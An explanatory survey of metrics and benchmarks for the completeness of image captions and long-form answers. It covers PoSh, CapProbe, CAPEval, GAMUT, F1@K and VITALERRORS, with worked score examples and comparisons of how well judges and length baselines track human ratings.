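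The misplaced water lowers both scores, a double penalty that the students had to avoid. PoSh doesn't correct mistakes before counting omissions, so it probably penalizes specific but wrong descriptions more than the students did.

Parsing errors also affect PoSh, which can't flag a relation as missing if it never enters the graph. When Ananthram and colleagues checked ten descriptions by hand, the parser had found 88% of the objects and 92% of the attributes but only 79% of the relations. They also answered 620 of PoSh's questions themselves. Measured against their answers, Qwen's had an F1 of 0.94 for mistakes and 0.75 for omissions at the best rating cut-off. These F1 scores are rough because the questions came from only two pairs of texts.

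### How closely PoSh matches the students

For each pair of descriptions, Ananthram and colleagues compared the difference in a metric's scores with the students' verdict. The table gives the correlations:

| Method | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoSh | 0.519 | 0.581 | 0.599 |
| LLaVA-Critic, an open judge model with 72 billion parameters | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5, given the image and the expert's description | 0.604 | 0.477 | 0.602 |
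| GPT-5, given only the expert's description | 0.511 | 0.421 | 0.540 |
| SPICE | 0.308 | 0.464 | 0.458 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.251 | 0.214 | 0.210 |
| Length | −0.270 | −0.002 | −0.160 |

PoSh was the best method for omissions, even though its language model is far smaller than LLaVA-Critic. GPT-5 was better at judging mistakes when it could see the image, and about equal to PoSh on overall quality. SPICE did about as well as GPT-5 on omissions, even though it dates from 2016. This suggests that checking the answer key item by item helps more with omissions than with mistakes. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that language models catch extra entries more readily than missing ones. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in September 2025, and a judge that reasoned at length might narrow the difference.

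Unlike PoSh, DCScore uses GPT-4o to break texts into small facts, as cap F1 does. Its correlation was 0.541 for mistakes, slightly above PoSh, but only 0.395 for omissions. Ananthram and colleagues attribute the lower figure to GPT-4o not extracting every detail from the expert's description. A language model may skip some facts when listing them, whereas a grammatical parser works through every sentence.

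A correlation of 0.581 is still modest, but disagreements among the students limit how high it could go. Their comparisons of omissions correlated at 0.501 with the museum expert's. That figure comes from only 30 pairs and a different formula, so it doesn't show that PoSh matches the students better than an expert does.

PoSh can also mark individual phrases, unlike a judge that gives a single grade. It located the students' omissions with an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.49 for random marking. A method that compares the elements of the two graphs by similarity of meaning, without asking questions, scored 0.63. These scores use the best cut-off for each method, so they are somewhat optimistic.

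Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on the paper's leaderboard of PoSh scores. Open models were close to commercial ones on mistakes but covered less of the experts' descriptions. Other researchers have started to use the dataset. *BEiTScore++* (2026) uses 100 of the artworks to test a caption metric that needs no reference on material other than photographs.

### Length as a baseline

The last row of the table shows a metric that simply prefers the longer description. In DOCENT, it was useless for judging omissions and misleading for judging mistakes, because longer descriptions tended to contain more mistakes. It did surprisingly well on an earlier set of human judgments.

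Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, asked graduate students in language processing which of two captions for a photograph was better. The photographs came from DOCCI, and the captions came from 14 models and DOCCI's human annotators. Between October 2024 and February 2025 the students cast 6,522 votes, taking 142 seconds each on average. The models' ranking by caption length correlated at 0.710 with their ranking by votes.

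That figure isn't directly comparable with the −0.002 in DOCENT, which concerns omissions in pairs of descriptions. Ananthram and colleagues also report that length correctly predicted the overall winner, or a tie, for 38.0% of pairs in DOCENT and 58.7% in CapArena. The CapArena result was better than SPICE's 41.7% and not very far below the 68% agreement that Cheng and colleagues found between human raters when they included ties.

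One likely reason is that CapArena's images are simple. Ananthram and colleagues count fewer than two objects in 64% of its photographs and fewer than two people in 95%, compared with 27% and 52% for DOCENT. Nearly every caption of a dog on a lawn will mention the dog and the lawn, so a better caption has to add further details, which makes it longer. With a crowded painting, a model has more ways to write at length without covering the scene. One model's description of a religious painting in DOCENT has whole sentences about how the fabrics are rendered and how the composition is balanced, while the expert notes who is holding whose hand.

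If this explanation is right, a benchmark of simple images can make length look like a good measure of quality, and developers who rely on it may reward models for writing more. The choice of images can also change which judge performs better. LLaVA-Critic was better than PoSh at ranking the models across all of CapArena, but PoSh did better on the photographs with three or more people, a subset with only 167 votes.

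The datasets differ in other ways, so the images may not be the whole explanation. CapArena's 14 models vary widely in ability, and the weakest, LLaVA-1.5, also writes very short captions. That is enough to produce some correlation between length and rank. DOCENT has only four models. Its students could also consult an expert's description, while CapArena's raters had only the photograph to check for omissions.

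That last difference may affect the raters themselves. Someone without an answer key can easily see that one caption mentions a detail and the other doesn't, but may never notice a detail that both leave out. Cheng and colleagues warned their raters that longer captions are not inherently better and told them to mark down a caption that was noticeably too long, but length still predicted the votes. The votes alone can't show whether length swayed the raters, as it probably did when people rated Sun and colleagues' news summaries, or whether the longer captions were more informative.

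Length clearly wasn't all that mattered. Cheng and colleagues also built an automated version of the benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. In that version, the model Hunyuan averaged 354 words per caption and scored −26, while GPT-4o averaged 116 words and scored 44. GPT-4o was judging its own captions, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The instructions for that judge include most of the human guidelines but omit the one about length. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses a similar prompt but adds an instruction to ignore length. Since a warning didn't remove the link between length and votes in CapArena, evaluators should probably also report the length-only baseline.

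### Training a model with PoSh

A metric that measures omissions well might also help train a model to make fewer of them. Ananthram and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 DOCENT artworks. The first learned to imitate the experts' descriptions. The second was trained with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote eight descriptions of each artwork and became more likely to produce the kind that received high PoSh scores.

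Seven graduate students in language processing then compared the two versions' descriptions of 40 other artworks. They scored each pair from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the version trained on PoSh:

| | Average score | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | +0.432 | 0.464 |
| Mistakes | −0.243 | 0.235 |
| Overall quality | +0.135 | 0.184 |

The PoSh version left out less, made more mistakes and was rated slightly better overall. Only the reduction in omissions is reasonably secure. If scores typically varied by about one point from pair to pair, the margin of error for 40 pairs would be roughly ±0.3. The reduction in omissions is larger than that, but the other two differences are not. The overall advantage adds up to about five points across the 40 pairs, so it would disappear if three slight preferences had gone the other way. The raters also barely agreed on overall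 quality, and the agreement figures come from only five artworks.

Even the gain on omissions can't be credited to PoSh alone, because the two versions differed in training method as well as in reward. Reinforcement learning with a different metric, perhaps even SPICE, might also have beaten imitation. Comparing several rewards under the same training method would settle this.

It is also unclear whether fewer omissions are worth more mistakes. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains captioning models on rubrics, uses an evaluation prompt in which the judge averages its scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity, each out of 10, then subtracts 1.5 times a hallucination score. One extra point of hallucination therefore cancels out 4.5 points of completeness, and the PoSh version could easily have lost by that standard. Blind readers, who can't check a description against the painting, might prefer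 either fewer omissions or fewer mistakes. All the students who judged descriptions for DOCENT were sighted, and Ananthram and colleagues acknowledge that future versions would benefit from involving blind and low-vision people directly.

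## Testing captions with question lists: CapProbe and similar benchmarks

Cap F1 and PoSh compare a caption with somebody else's description of the image. Another method tests what a reader can learn from the caption alone. An evaluator writes questions about the image and gives them to a language model with the caption but not the image. If the caption never mentions the colour of a market cart, the model can't determine it, and the evaluator has found an omission.

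Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, built a test of this kind with 25,650 multiple-choice questions about 346 images, or 74 per image. An earlier benchmark, CaptionQA, has about 50 per image. CapProbe works as follows:

1. Software divides each image into regions, such as a person, a wall or the sky. There are 1,868 regions in total, or 5.4 per image.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro records each region's position, type, colours, materials, text and activity.
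3. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 use these records and the image to write questions with four options each.
4. A program removes near-duplicates, and three people check the remaining questions, spending about 28 seconds on each.
5. The model under test describes the image in detail.
6. Another model, Qwen3-32B, answers the questions using only the caption. It can also choose a fifth option, "Uncertain", if the caption doesn't contain the answer.

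The fifth option separates missing facts from wrong ones. Suppose the cart is green. If the caption doesn't give its colour, the reader should choose "Uncertain". If the caption calls it blue, the reader should choose blue, which counts as a wrong answer. But if the caption calls it yellow and yellow isn't an option, the reader may choose "Uncertain", so a wrong fact counts as a missing one.

### The scores on ten questions

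CapProbe has three main accuracy measures:

- Coverage = questions answered / all questions
- Effective Accuracy = correct answers / questions answered
- Overall Accuracy = correct answers / all questions

Choosing "Uncertain" doesn't count as answering, so Overall Accuracy equals Coverage times Effective Accuracy. Density is Overall Accuracy divided by the caption's length in tokens (words or parts of words), times 1,000. Suppose that two captions of the same image face ten questions:

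| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 250 |
| Correct, wrong, "Uncertain" | 5, 1, 4 | 6, 2, 2 |
| Coverage | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Effective Accuracy | 5/6 = 0.83 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Overall Accuracy | 5/10 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Density | 5.0 | 2.4 |

Overall Accuracy is closest to recall, since Coverage also counts facts that the caption gets wrong. Effective Accuracy resembles precision but applies only to the facts on the list, so mentioning a dog that isn't in the image lowers the score only if one of the questions is about the dog.

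Mean density and global density are two ways to average density over several images. If the captions in the table described two different images with ten questions each, the mean density would be (5.0 + 2.4) / 2 = 3.7, and the global density would be 11 correct answers / (10 × 100 + 10 × 250) × 1,000 = 3.1. Global density gives more weight to long captions and to images with many questions.

Density alone is a poor basis for ranking captions. A ten-token caption that answers only one of the ten questions has a density of 10, twice that of caption A.

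### Coverage and length in CapProbe

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. The table shows seven of them:

| Model | Coverage | Effective Accuracy | Overall Accuracy | Tokens per caption | Global density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% | 561 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.7% | 93.2% | 63.1% | 433 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.7% | 93.0% | 61.1% | 553 | 1.09 |
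| Kimi-K2.5 | 59.9% | 93.3% | 55.9% | 303 | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% | 349 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% | 222 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% | 173 | 1.91 |

The models differed mainly in how much they left out. Coverage varied by 37 points across the 13 models, while Effective Accuracy varied by less than two. Counts, camera angles and attributes such as colour and texture were the weakest categories.

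Longer captions usually covered more. The correlation between length and Coverage across the 13 models is about 0.88, calculated from the published averages. One exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which wrote 28% more than Qwen3.7-Plus but covered slightly less. The extra words also brought diminishing returns. Gemini's captions were about two and a half times as long as GPT-5.5's but had little more than half the density.

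Gemini's lead calls for some caution because Gemini also described the regions and helped write the questions. Its captions may therefore favor the same kinds of detail as the questions. The human checkers could correct false answers, but that wouldn't remove a bias toward certain kinds of detail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with questions from other models.

### How much a reader can guess

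A reader that guesses at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The "Uncertain" option is meant to prevent guessing, but readers differ in how readily they choose it. When Huang and colleagues rescored the top three models with other readers, Gemini's Overall Accuracy was 43.3% with Qwen3-8B and 78.2% with Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking of the three models stayed the same.

Guessing also shrinks the differences between captions, because less complete captions leave more questions to guess at. If Qwen3-32B had guessed at random instead of choosing "Uncertain", Gemini's score would have risen from 68.7% to about 75.3% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to about 50.3%. The gap between them would have fallen from 34 points to 25.

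Some questions are easier to guess than that. To avoid ambiguity, the question writers had to identify each object by its position and distinctive features, which can give away the answer. One question is about the role of a young man "holding a microphone and a skateboard", and the options are security guard, performer or speaker, audience member, and stagehand. Another is about the shape of the silver head on his microphone, and the answer is "spherical". A reader could probably answer both without a caption.

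Huang and colleagues don't report the obvious check, which is to give the reader the questions with no caption and see how many it gets right. If Qwen3-32B had guessed at random wherever it answered "Uncertain", its scores for the top three models would each still be about three points lower than Llama's. Llama may have used clues in the questions or inferred more from the captions.

### One fact per image, or fifty

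*What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents CAPability, a benchmark that avoids listing everything in an image. It divides captions into 12 dimensions, such as object colour, written text and camera angle, with roughly 1,000 images or videos for each. For the object dimension, three models list the objects present, another model merges the lists and picks one object at random, and people check the choice. The researchers reason that random choices over enough images will approximate the result of checking everything.

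The method can estimate how often a model omits a kind of detail, but it can't measure how complete any one caption is. It also can't select an object that all three models overlook.

A judge marks each chosen fact as correct, wrong or missing in the caption. The resulting "recall" score is the same as CapProbe's Overall Accuracy, "precision" is the same as its Effective Accuracy, and "hit rate" is the same as its Coverage.

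CAPability also has a measure called "know but cannot tell", which is the share of facts that a model gets right when asked directly about an image but omits or gets wrong in its caption. The share was 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 43% for Qwen2-VL-72B, although their accuracy on the direct questions was almost the same. These models are now old, and some correct answers may have been guesses, but the result suggests that many omissions are of things the model can see.

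In CAPEval (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), human annotators wrote a long caption for each of 300 images, then split it into a checklist of about 50 facts. A judge sees only the model's caption and marks each fact as correctly described, incorrectly described or not mentioned. There are no answer options to guess from, but the right answer to every item in the published example is "yes", so a judge that tends to agree would inflate the scores.

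That example, a photograph of an amusement park, shows how a human checklist can be uneven. Nine of the 56 items concern a woman in a black coat and pink headscarf who stands near a pool, so a caption that leaves her out loses 16% of the list. Several of the nine repeat each other, including two about the headscarf and two about which way she is facing. The annotator's caption also mentions her white shoes and a building with pinkish walls, but no item covers either.

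CAPEval's Coverage also counts facts that the caption gets wrong. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B have similar Coverage, at 43.5% and 45.0%, but their Precision, the share of covered facts that are correct, is 45.1% and 73.5%. Multiplying Coverage by Precision gives the share of all facts that each model described correctly, which is about 20% for the first and 33% for the second.

For CAPEval, Liu and colleagues also tested whether these differences matter when captions are used as training data. They trained models on captions from ten captioners and kept everything else the same. Higher Coverage predicted better performance by models that answer questions about images, and higher Precision predicted better performance by image generators. The evidence for Coverage is weaker, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.047 in the two tests. The effects of Coverage and Precision are hard to separate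 because there were only ten captioners and the two scores tended to rise together.

### Rubrics with essential facts

The third approach emphasizes importance more. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,038 images dense with information, including documents, charts and app screens, for *PerceptionRubrics*. Three models caption each image, then review and rewrite the captions until they agree on the best one. The researchers discard images on which the models don't agree, and people check the rest. The final captions average 770 words.

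Gemini 3 Pro turns each caption into about ten criteria. Roughly four are essential facts, and six are details that other models often got wrong or left out. A caption that fails any essential criterion scores zero. One that meets all four essential criteria but misses one of the six details scores 5/6, or 0.83.

This rule suits a bank statement with a wrong digit better than a street scene with many equally valid descriptions. It also makes the score depend heavily on which facts the rubric writer considered essential. Ten criteria can't cover much of a 770-word caption, and discarding images the models disagree on may remove some of the hardest cases.

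Wei and colleagues report almost no correlation between caption length and score (−0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi-K2.6). They conclude that the benchmark doesn't reward verbosity, but they calculated each correlation from one model's captions of different images. Busy images tend to produce longer captions and are also harder to describe correctly, which could hide a benefit from length. Comparing short and long captions of the same image would be a better test.

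The scores ranked five models in the same order as Vision Arena, where people vote on models' replies to prompts with images. This agreement is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and the votes weren't specifically about captions.

### Whether human-written lists change the rankings

CapProbe and CAPEval have four models in common. The last column multiplies CAPEval's Coverage by its Precision to estimate the share of facts that each model described correctly:

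| Model | CapProbe Coverage | CapProbe Overall Accuracy | CAPEval Coverage | CAPEval correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 68.7% | 80.2% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.4% | 56.2% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 55.1% | 63.2% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% | 58% |

Gemini comes first on both lists, so its lead in CapProbe probably isn't just because it helped write the questions. GPT-5.5 moves from last to second by Coverage and to third by correct share, narrowly behind Qwen3-VL-32B.

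Human authorship may not explain GPT-5.5's improvement. PerceptionRubrics, whose criteria come from a model, also ranks GPT-5.5 above Kimi-K2.5, while CapProbe ranks it below. GPT-5.5 did badly on the CapProbe questions even though it helped write them. The benchmarks also use different images and judges, and either could affect the ranking. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need to score the same captions against both a human-written and a model-written list.

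### Training captioners on the scores

CapRL trains captioners by rewarding captions that let a language model answer more questions. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* compares two CapRL models with the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. A judge preferred the first CapRL model's captions in 43% of comparisons and the second's in 19%. This is weak evidence against question rewards, because the first model has half as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-8B and the second comes from a different model family.

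The same study uses rubrics as the reward. The captioner, which starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, writes 16 captions of an image. A second model receives the image, two reference captions and four of the 16 captions, and writes weighted pass-or-fail criteria. It then uses these to score all 16 captions without seeing the image. The captioner's updates are gradually applied to the second model so that the criteria keep pace with the captions.

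A loosely worded criterion can miss errors in a caption. In one example, a web page shows cars in four columns, but the caption says there are two columns. The caption would still pass a criterion that only requires "a grid of cars". The researchers therefore tell the rubric writer to require exact details when they are important and clearly visible. If an image shows exactly five masks and the number matters, a caption that says "multiple masks" should fail.

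A judge preferred the trained model's captions to those of the original Qwen3-VL-8B in 72.8% of comparisons, up from 52.7% before the rubric stage. The judge always saw the new caption first, which may have inflated both figures but is unlikely to explain the gain. The CaptionQA score rose from 80.4 for the original model to 84.2 after training, so the captions also helped a reader answer questions that weren't part of the reward.

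Training on such scores doesn't always make captions longer. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026) tested FeedQuill, a method that splits captions into small facts and rewards their F1. Their version also rewarded similarity to the image and to reference captions. Average length fell from 348 words to 164. Recall, measured with multiple-choice questions answered from the caption alone, barely changed, from 0.600 to 0.597. Precision rose slightly, from 0.788 to 0.797.

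Their own method, SimLoss, trains the captioner's internal representation of an image to match one from a separate image model, without using questions or rubrics. One version shortened captions to 115 words, with a recall of 0.599 and a precision of 0.849.

Recall stayed between 0.595 and 0.602 for all eight methods Jain and colleagues tested, even though the longest captions had three times as many words as the shortest. The researchers conclude that the shorter captions convey about as much as the long ones. It is also possible that the questions weren't sensitive enough to detect what the cuts removed. If the questions mostly concern prominent objects, or if the reader can guess many of the answers, a caption could lose much of its detail without its recall falling.

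## Scoring the completeness of open-ended answers: GAMUT

A request for a biography of Mary I of England doesn't limit what the answer can cover the way a photograph limits its caption. Evaluators at first avoided this problem by measuring only whether an answer's statements were true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write biographies, split each one into short statements containing a single piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. Every statement counts equally, and the average excludes cases where a model declines to write a biography.

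FActScore measures precision but not recall, so Min and colleagues warned that a short, safe answer can score very well. Two open models in their tests, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, had similar scores, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 facts and Alpaca's about 17. One accurate biography of Mary I mentions her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she regained her place and became queen.

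Amatya and colleagues compared training methods and found an extreme case. A model trained with a method that relies on short questions and answers responded to requests for biographies in about three words. It had the highest precision in the comparison, 0.37, but averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer.

### F1@K: a number in place of a list

In 2024 Jerry Wei and co-workers added recall to this kind of score. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that they thought it impossible in most cases to list every claim an ideal long answer should contain, so they replaced the list with a number, K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

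Suppose one biography makes three claims, all true, and another makes 30, of which 24 are true. FActScore scores the first 1.00 and the second 0.80. With K set to 20, the first has a recall of 0.15 and an F1@K of 0.26, while the second has a recall of 1.00 and an F1@K of 0.89.

The result depends heavily on K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so the standard for completeness depends on which models are tested. Amatya and colleagues rescored one model's biographies using medians from different groups of models, and the same texts scored 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29.

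F1@K also gives credit for any true fact, even if it is irrelevant to the prompt. In one of Amatya and colleagues' examples, a model was asked to write about a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The answer included nothing about Suarez's life, but nearly all of its claims had support. If it made 13 claims and all were true, its F1@K would be 0.79 with K at 20, more than twice the average for the untrained model's biographies.

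### GAMUT's answer keys

To penalize that omission, an evaluator needs to know which facts belong in the answer. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta with a separate answer key for each of its 1,813 questions. These are questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view, such as what a dish is, what goes into it and how to cook it. Most of the images are real photographs taken with smart glasses, and their subjects include plants, food, vehicles and buildings.

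Chen and colleagues object to answer keys that are flat lists of required facts. If someone asks which traditional dishes use an ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. If someone asks how an everyday object developed, an answer can mention every stage correctly but put them in the wrong order. GAMUT therefore sorts the content of a good answer into five types of item, and fixed rules turn each item into pass-or-fail checks that a judge can apply one at a time:

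| Item type | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | The name of the dish | One |
| Strict list, where every entry is required | The core ingredients | One per entry |
| Flexible list, where the answer needs enough entries but no particular one | Dishes that use an ingredient | One or two for a minimum number, plus extra credit for more |
| Process | The steps in cooking the dish | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
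| Relationship | Why a lead glaze runs during firing | One for the related thing, plus one for each aspect of the connection |

Each item also belongs to an importance tier. Answer-Critical items must appear in a correct answer, Valuable items clearly improve it, and Context items are helpful background. Most checks inherit the tier of their item, but optional steps and extra credit on flexible lists move down one tier, so an answer can't make up for a missing essential with a few extras of the same value.

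Flexible lists occur in 86% of the rubrics. In Chen and colleagues' example, an Answer-Critical list of seven dishes produces eight checks. One Answer-Critical check requires the answer to mention at least two of the dishes, and seven Valuable checks cover the dishes individually. For lists of more than seven items, the extra credit comes from a few checks with higher minimums instead of one check per item, which keeps dozens of minor checks from dominating the rubric.

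Suppose that these eight checks are the whole rubric. The Answer-Critical tier normally has twice the weight of the Valuable tier, so it would contribute two thirds of the score:

| Dishes in the answer | Answer-Critical | Valuable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the list | 1/1 | 2/7 | 0.76 |
| Five from the list | 1/1 | 5/7 | 0.90 |
| All seven | 1/1 | 7/7 | 1.00 |
| Two genuine dishes that aren't on the list | 0/1 | 0/7 | 0.00 |

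The first two dishes earn most of the credit, which is consistent with the idea that no particular dish is required. The last row shows that a flexible list still has to be nearly complete. Naming a dish outside the seven doesn't affect the score, so a knowledgeable answer with two unusual dishes scores no higher than an answer with none.

### How GAMUT scores an answer

The judge gives each check one of four verdicts: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. An answer that gives a plant's genus but not its species partly meets a check for the species, while the wrong genus contradicts it. The score for a tier is:

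- tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

An answer that meets 6 checks and omits 4 has a tier score of 6/10 = 0.60. If it contradicts one of those four checks instead of omitting it, the score falls to (6 − 2) / (6 + 3 + 2) = 4/11 = 0.36. The contradiction subtracts two points from the numerator and counts as two checks in the denominator, which keeps the score between −1 (every check contradicted) and 1 (every check met).

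The final score gives the Answer-Critical tier a weight of 0.6, Valuable 0.3 and Context 0.1. A rubric has on average 5.9, 5.8 and 3.5 checks in these tiers, so one check is typically worth about 0.10, 0.05 or 0.03. An answer that meets all the Answer-Critical checks and no others scores 0.60, which Chen and colleagues consider roughly a passing mark.

GAMUT penalizes contradictions only on points that its rubric checks. False statements about anything else don't lower the score, and neither do extra words. GAMUT therefore measures recall with a penalty for some errors, and it can't replace a precision score.

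### Results, judges and the text-only version

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. The table gives the scores of seven, as percentages, and the share of checks with each of three verdicts:

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
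| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4% | 39.8% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Every model left out far more than it got wrong, but the penalty for contradictions still affects the ranking. Qwen3-VL 235B met about ten percentage points more of the checks than GPT-4o, but it scored slightly lower because it contradicted more of them and did worse on the essentials.

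Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the main judge and the top-scoring model. To test for bias, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B grade all the answers too. Claude produced the same ranking as Gemini, with every score within two points, and neither scored its own answers noticeably higher than the other did. Qwen was more lenient by 4 to 11 points, and the two models that gained the most were both Qwen models. That could be favouritism, but these two models also had the highest contradiction rates, so they would gain the most from any judge that overlooks contradictions.

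All three judges used the same rubrics, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in what the rubrics require. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed many of the questions, searched the web for evidence and drafted the rubrics. A small team at Meta then revised the drafts, after finding that a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on them. The team could remove errors and add missing facts, but a draft still influences what its editors think to include. Gemini also helped write the questions for CapProbe and ranked first there too, but it stayed first when scored on a checklist written by people. The same check on GAMUT would need rubrics that people wrote from scratch.

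Models miss some checks because they misidentify the object. A model that mistakes one dish for another will leave out most of the right ingredients, even if it could have listed them for the correct dish. Chen and colleagues therefore rewrote 1,806 of the questions to name their subject, and removed the check for identifying it. Every model improved, by between 7 and 22 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 73.7, so misidentification explains only part of its shortfall. The ranking stayed broadly the same, although Claude Opus 4.8, which gained the least, fell from third to fifth.

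Chen and colleagues don't report how long the answers were. In CapProbe, longer captions usually covered more, and GAMUT has no length penalty to discourage exhaustive answers. Part of the 16-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 could come from differences in length. Asking all the models for answers of the same length would help settle this.

### Aspects and importance-weighted facts

*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues, 2025) presents ICAT, which uses coarser units than GAMUT's checks. ICAT splits an answer into claims, verifies them, and identifies which aspects of the question they address. Suppose someone asks about moving to a city, and the expected aspects are housing, transport, schools and jobs. An answer with 20 true facts about housing has an F1@K of 1.00 when K is 20, but covers only one of the four aspects. An answer with one true fact about each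 aspect has an F1@K of 0.33 but covers all four.

*Plan-and-Refine* (2025) describes three versions of ICAT. The first takes the list of aspects, and the links between aspects and documents, from existing annotations. In the second, a language model makes the links, and in the third it also writes the list of aspects. All three combine coverage with factual accuracy in an F score. Samarinas and colleagues found that ICAT scores correlated strongly with human judgments on questions from a TREC web search task. Counting aspects makes it harder for an answer to score well by dwelling on one topic, but an answer can cover an aspect without saying much about it.

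Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, keep individual facts as the units and weight them. Their program searches for documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. If the two ratings count equally, the formulas are:

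- importance = (relevance − 1) / 4 + (salience − 1) / 4
- weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

Suppose the answer key for a woman's biography has three facts. Her election as president has ratings of 5 and 5, which give it an importance of 2. Her law degree has ratings of 3 and 3, for an importance of 1, and her school's name has ratings of 2 and 1, for an importance of 0.25. An answer that mentions only the degree and the school has a plain recall of 2/3 = 0.67 but a weighted recall of 1.25/3.25 = 0.38.

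Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. The models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list, which suggests that they tend to drop lesser details first. On one set, drawn from varied web sources, precision ranged from 20% to 33% and unweighted recall from 4% to 9%. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, recall was higher than precision for three of the six models. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that models do much better on precision than on recall.

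LongFact also provides some evidence about how length affects recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact in the answer key, with a recall of 44.4% and a precision of 28.6%. GPT-4o mini made only 5.2 claims per fact, but its recall was nearly as high, at 42.6%, and its precision was ten percentage points higher. It apparently made up for most of the difference in length by choosing the right facts more often.

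The absolute percentages mean little because they depend on which documents the search returns. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 8% on Jafari and colleagues' biographies. Amatya and colleagues measured 35% for the same model when they checked its biographies against web search results, and 14% when they used only the subject's Wikipedia article. The two studies used biographies of different people, but Amatya and colleagues' two scores are for the same texts.

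### Removing the most important fact

Weights are useful only if the score changes when important information is missing. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces VITALERRORS to test this. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then produced two altered versions of every answer, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the original answer opens by saying that he was Apache. One altered version omits that sentence, and the other says he was Sioux.

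The table compares the original answers with those that had lost the key information. "Single-answer" questions, such as the one about Geronimo, ask for a particular fact, while "open-ended" ones ask for a general account:

| Score | Open-ended, original | Open-ended, key fact removed | Single-answer, original | Single-answer, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
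| Recall of all nuggets | 24.4 | 18.6 | 27.7 | 19.1 |
| Recall of vital nuggets | 40.9 | 29.9 | 52.4 | 27.5 |

FActScore didn't change, as expected, because it measures only what remains. Nugget recall fell by about a quarter on open-ended questions and almost a third on single-answer ones, though Wanner and colleagues also call it insensitive.

Much of that fall probably reflects how much text GPT-4o cut overall. The edits were supposed to be minimal, but the altered answers contained 31% fewer claims on open-ended questions and 24% fewer on single-answer ones. Recall of all nuggets fell roughly in line with those cuts. Only recall of vital nuggets on single-answer questions fell much further, by 48%. On open-ended questions it fell by 27%, so restricting the score to vital nuggets did little to distinguish the loss of a key fact from the general loss of content.

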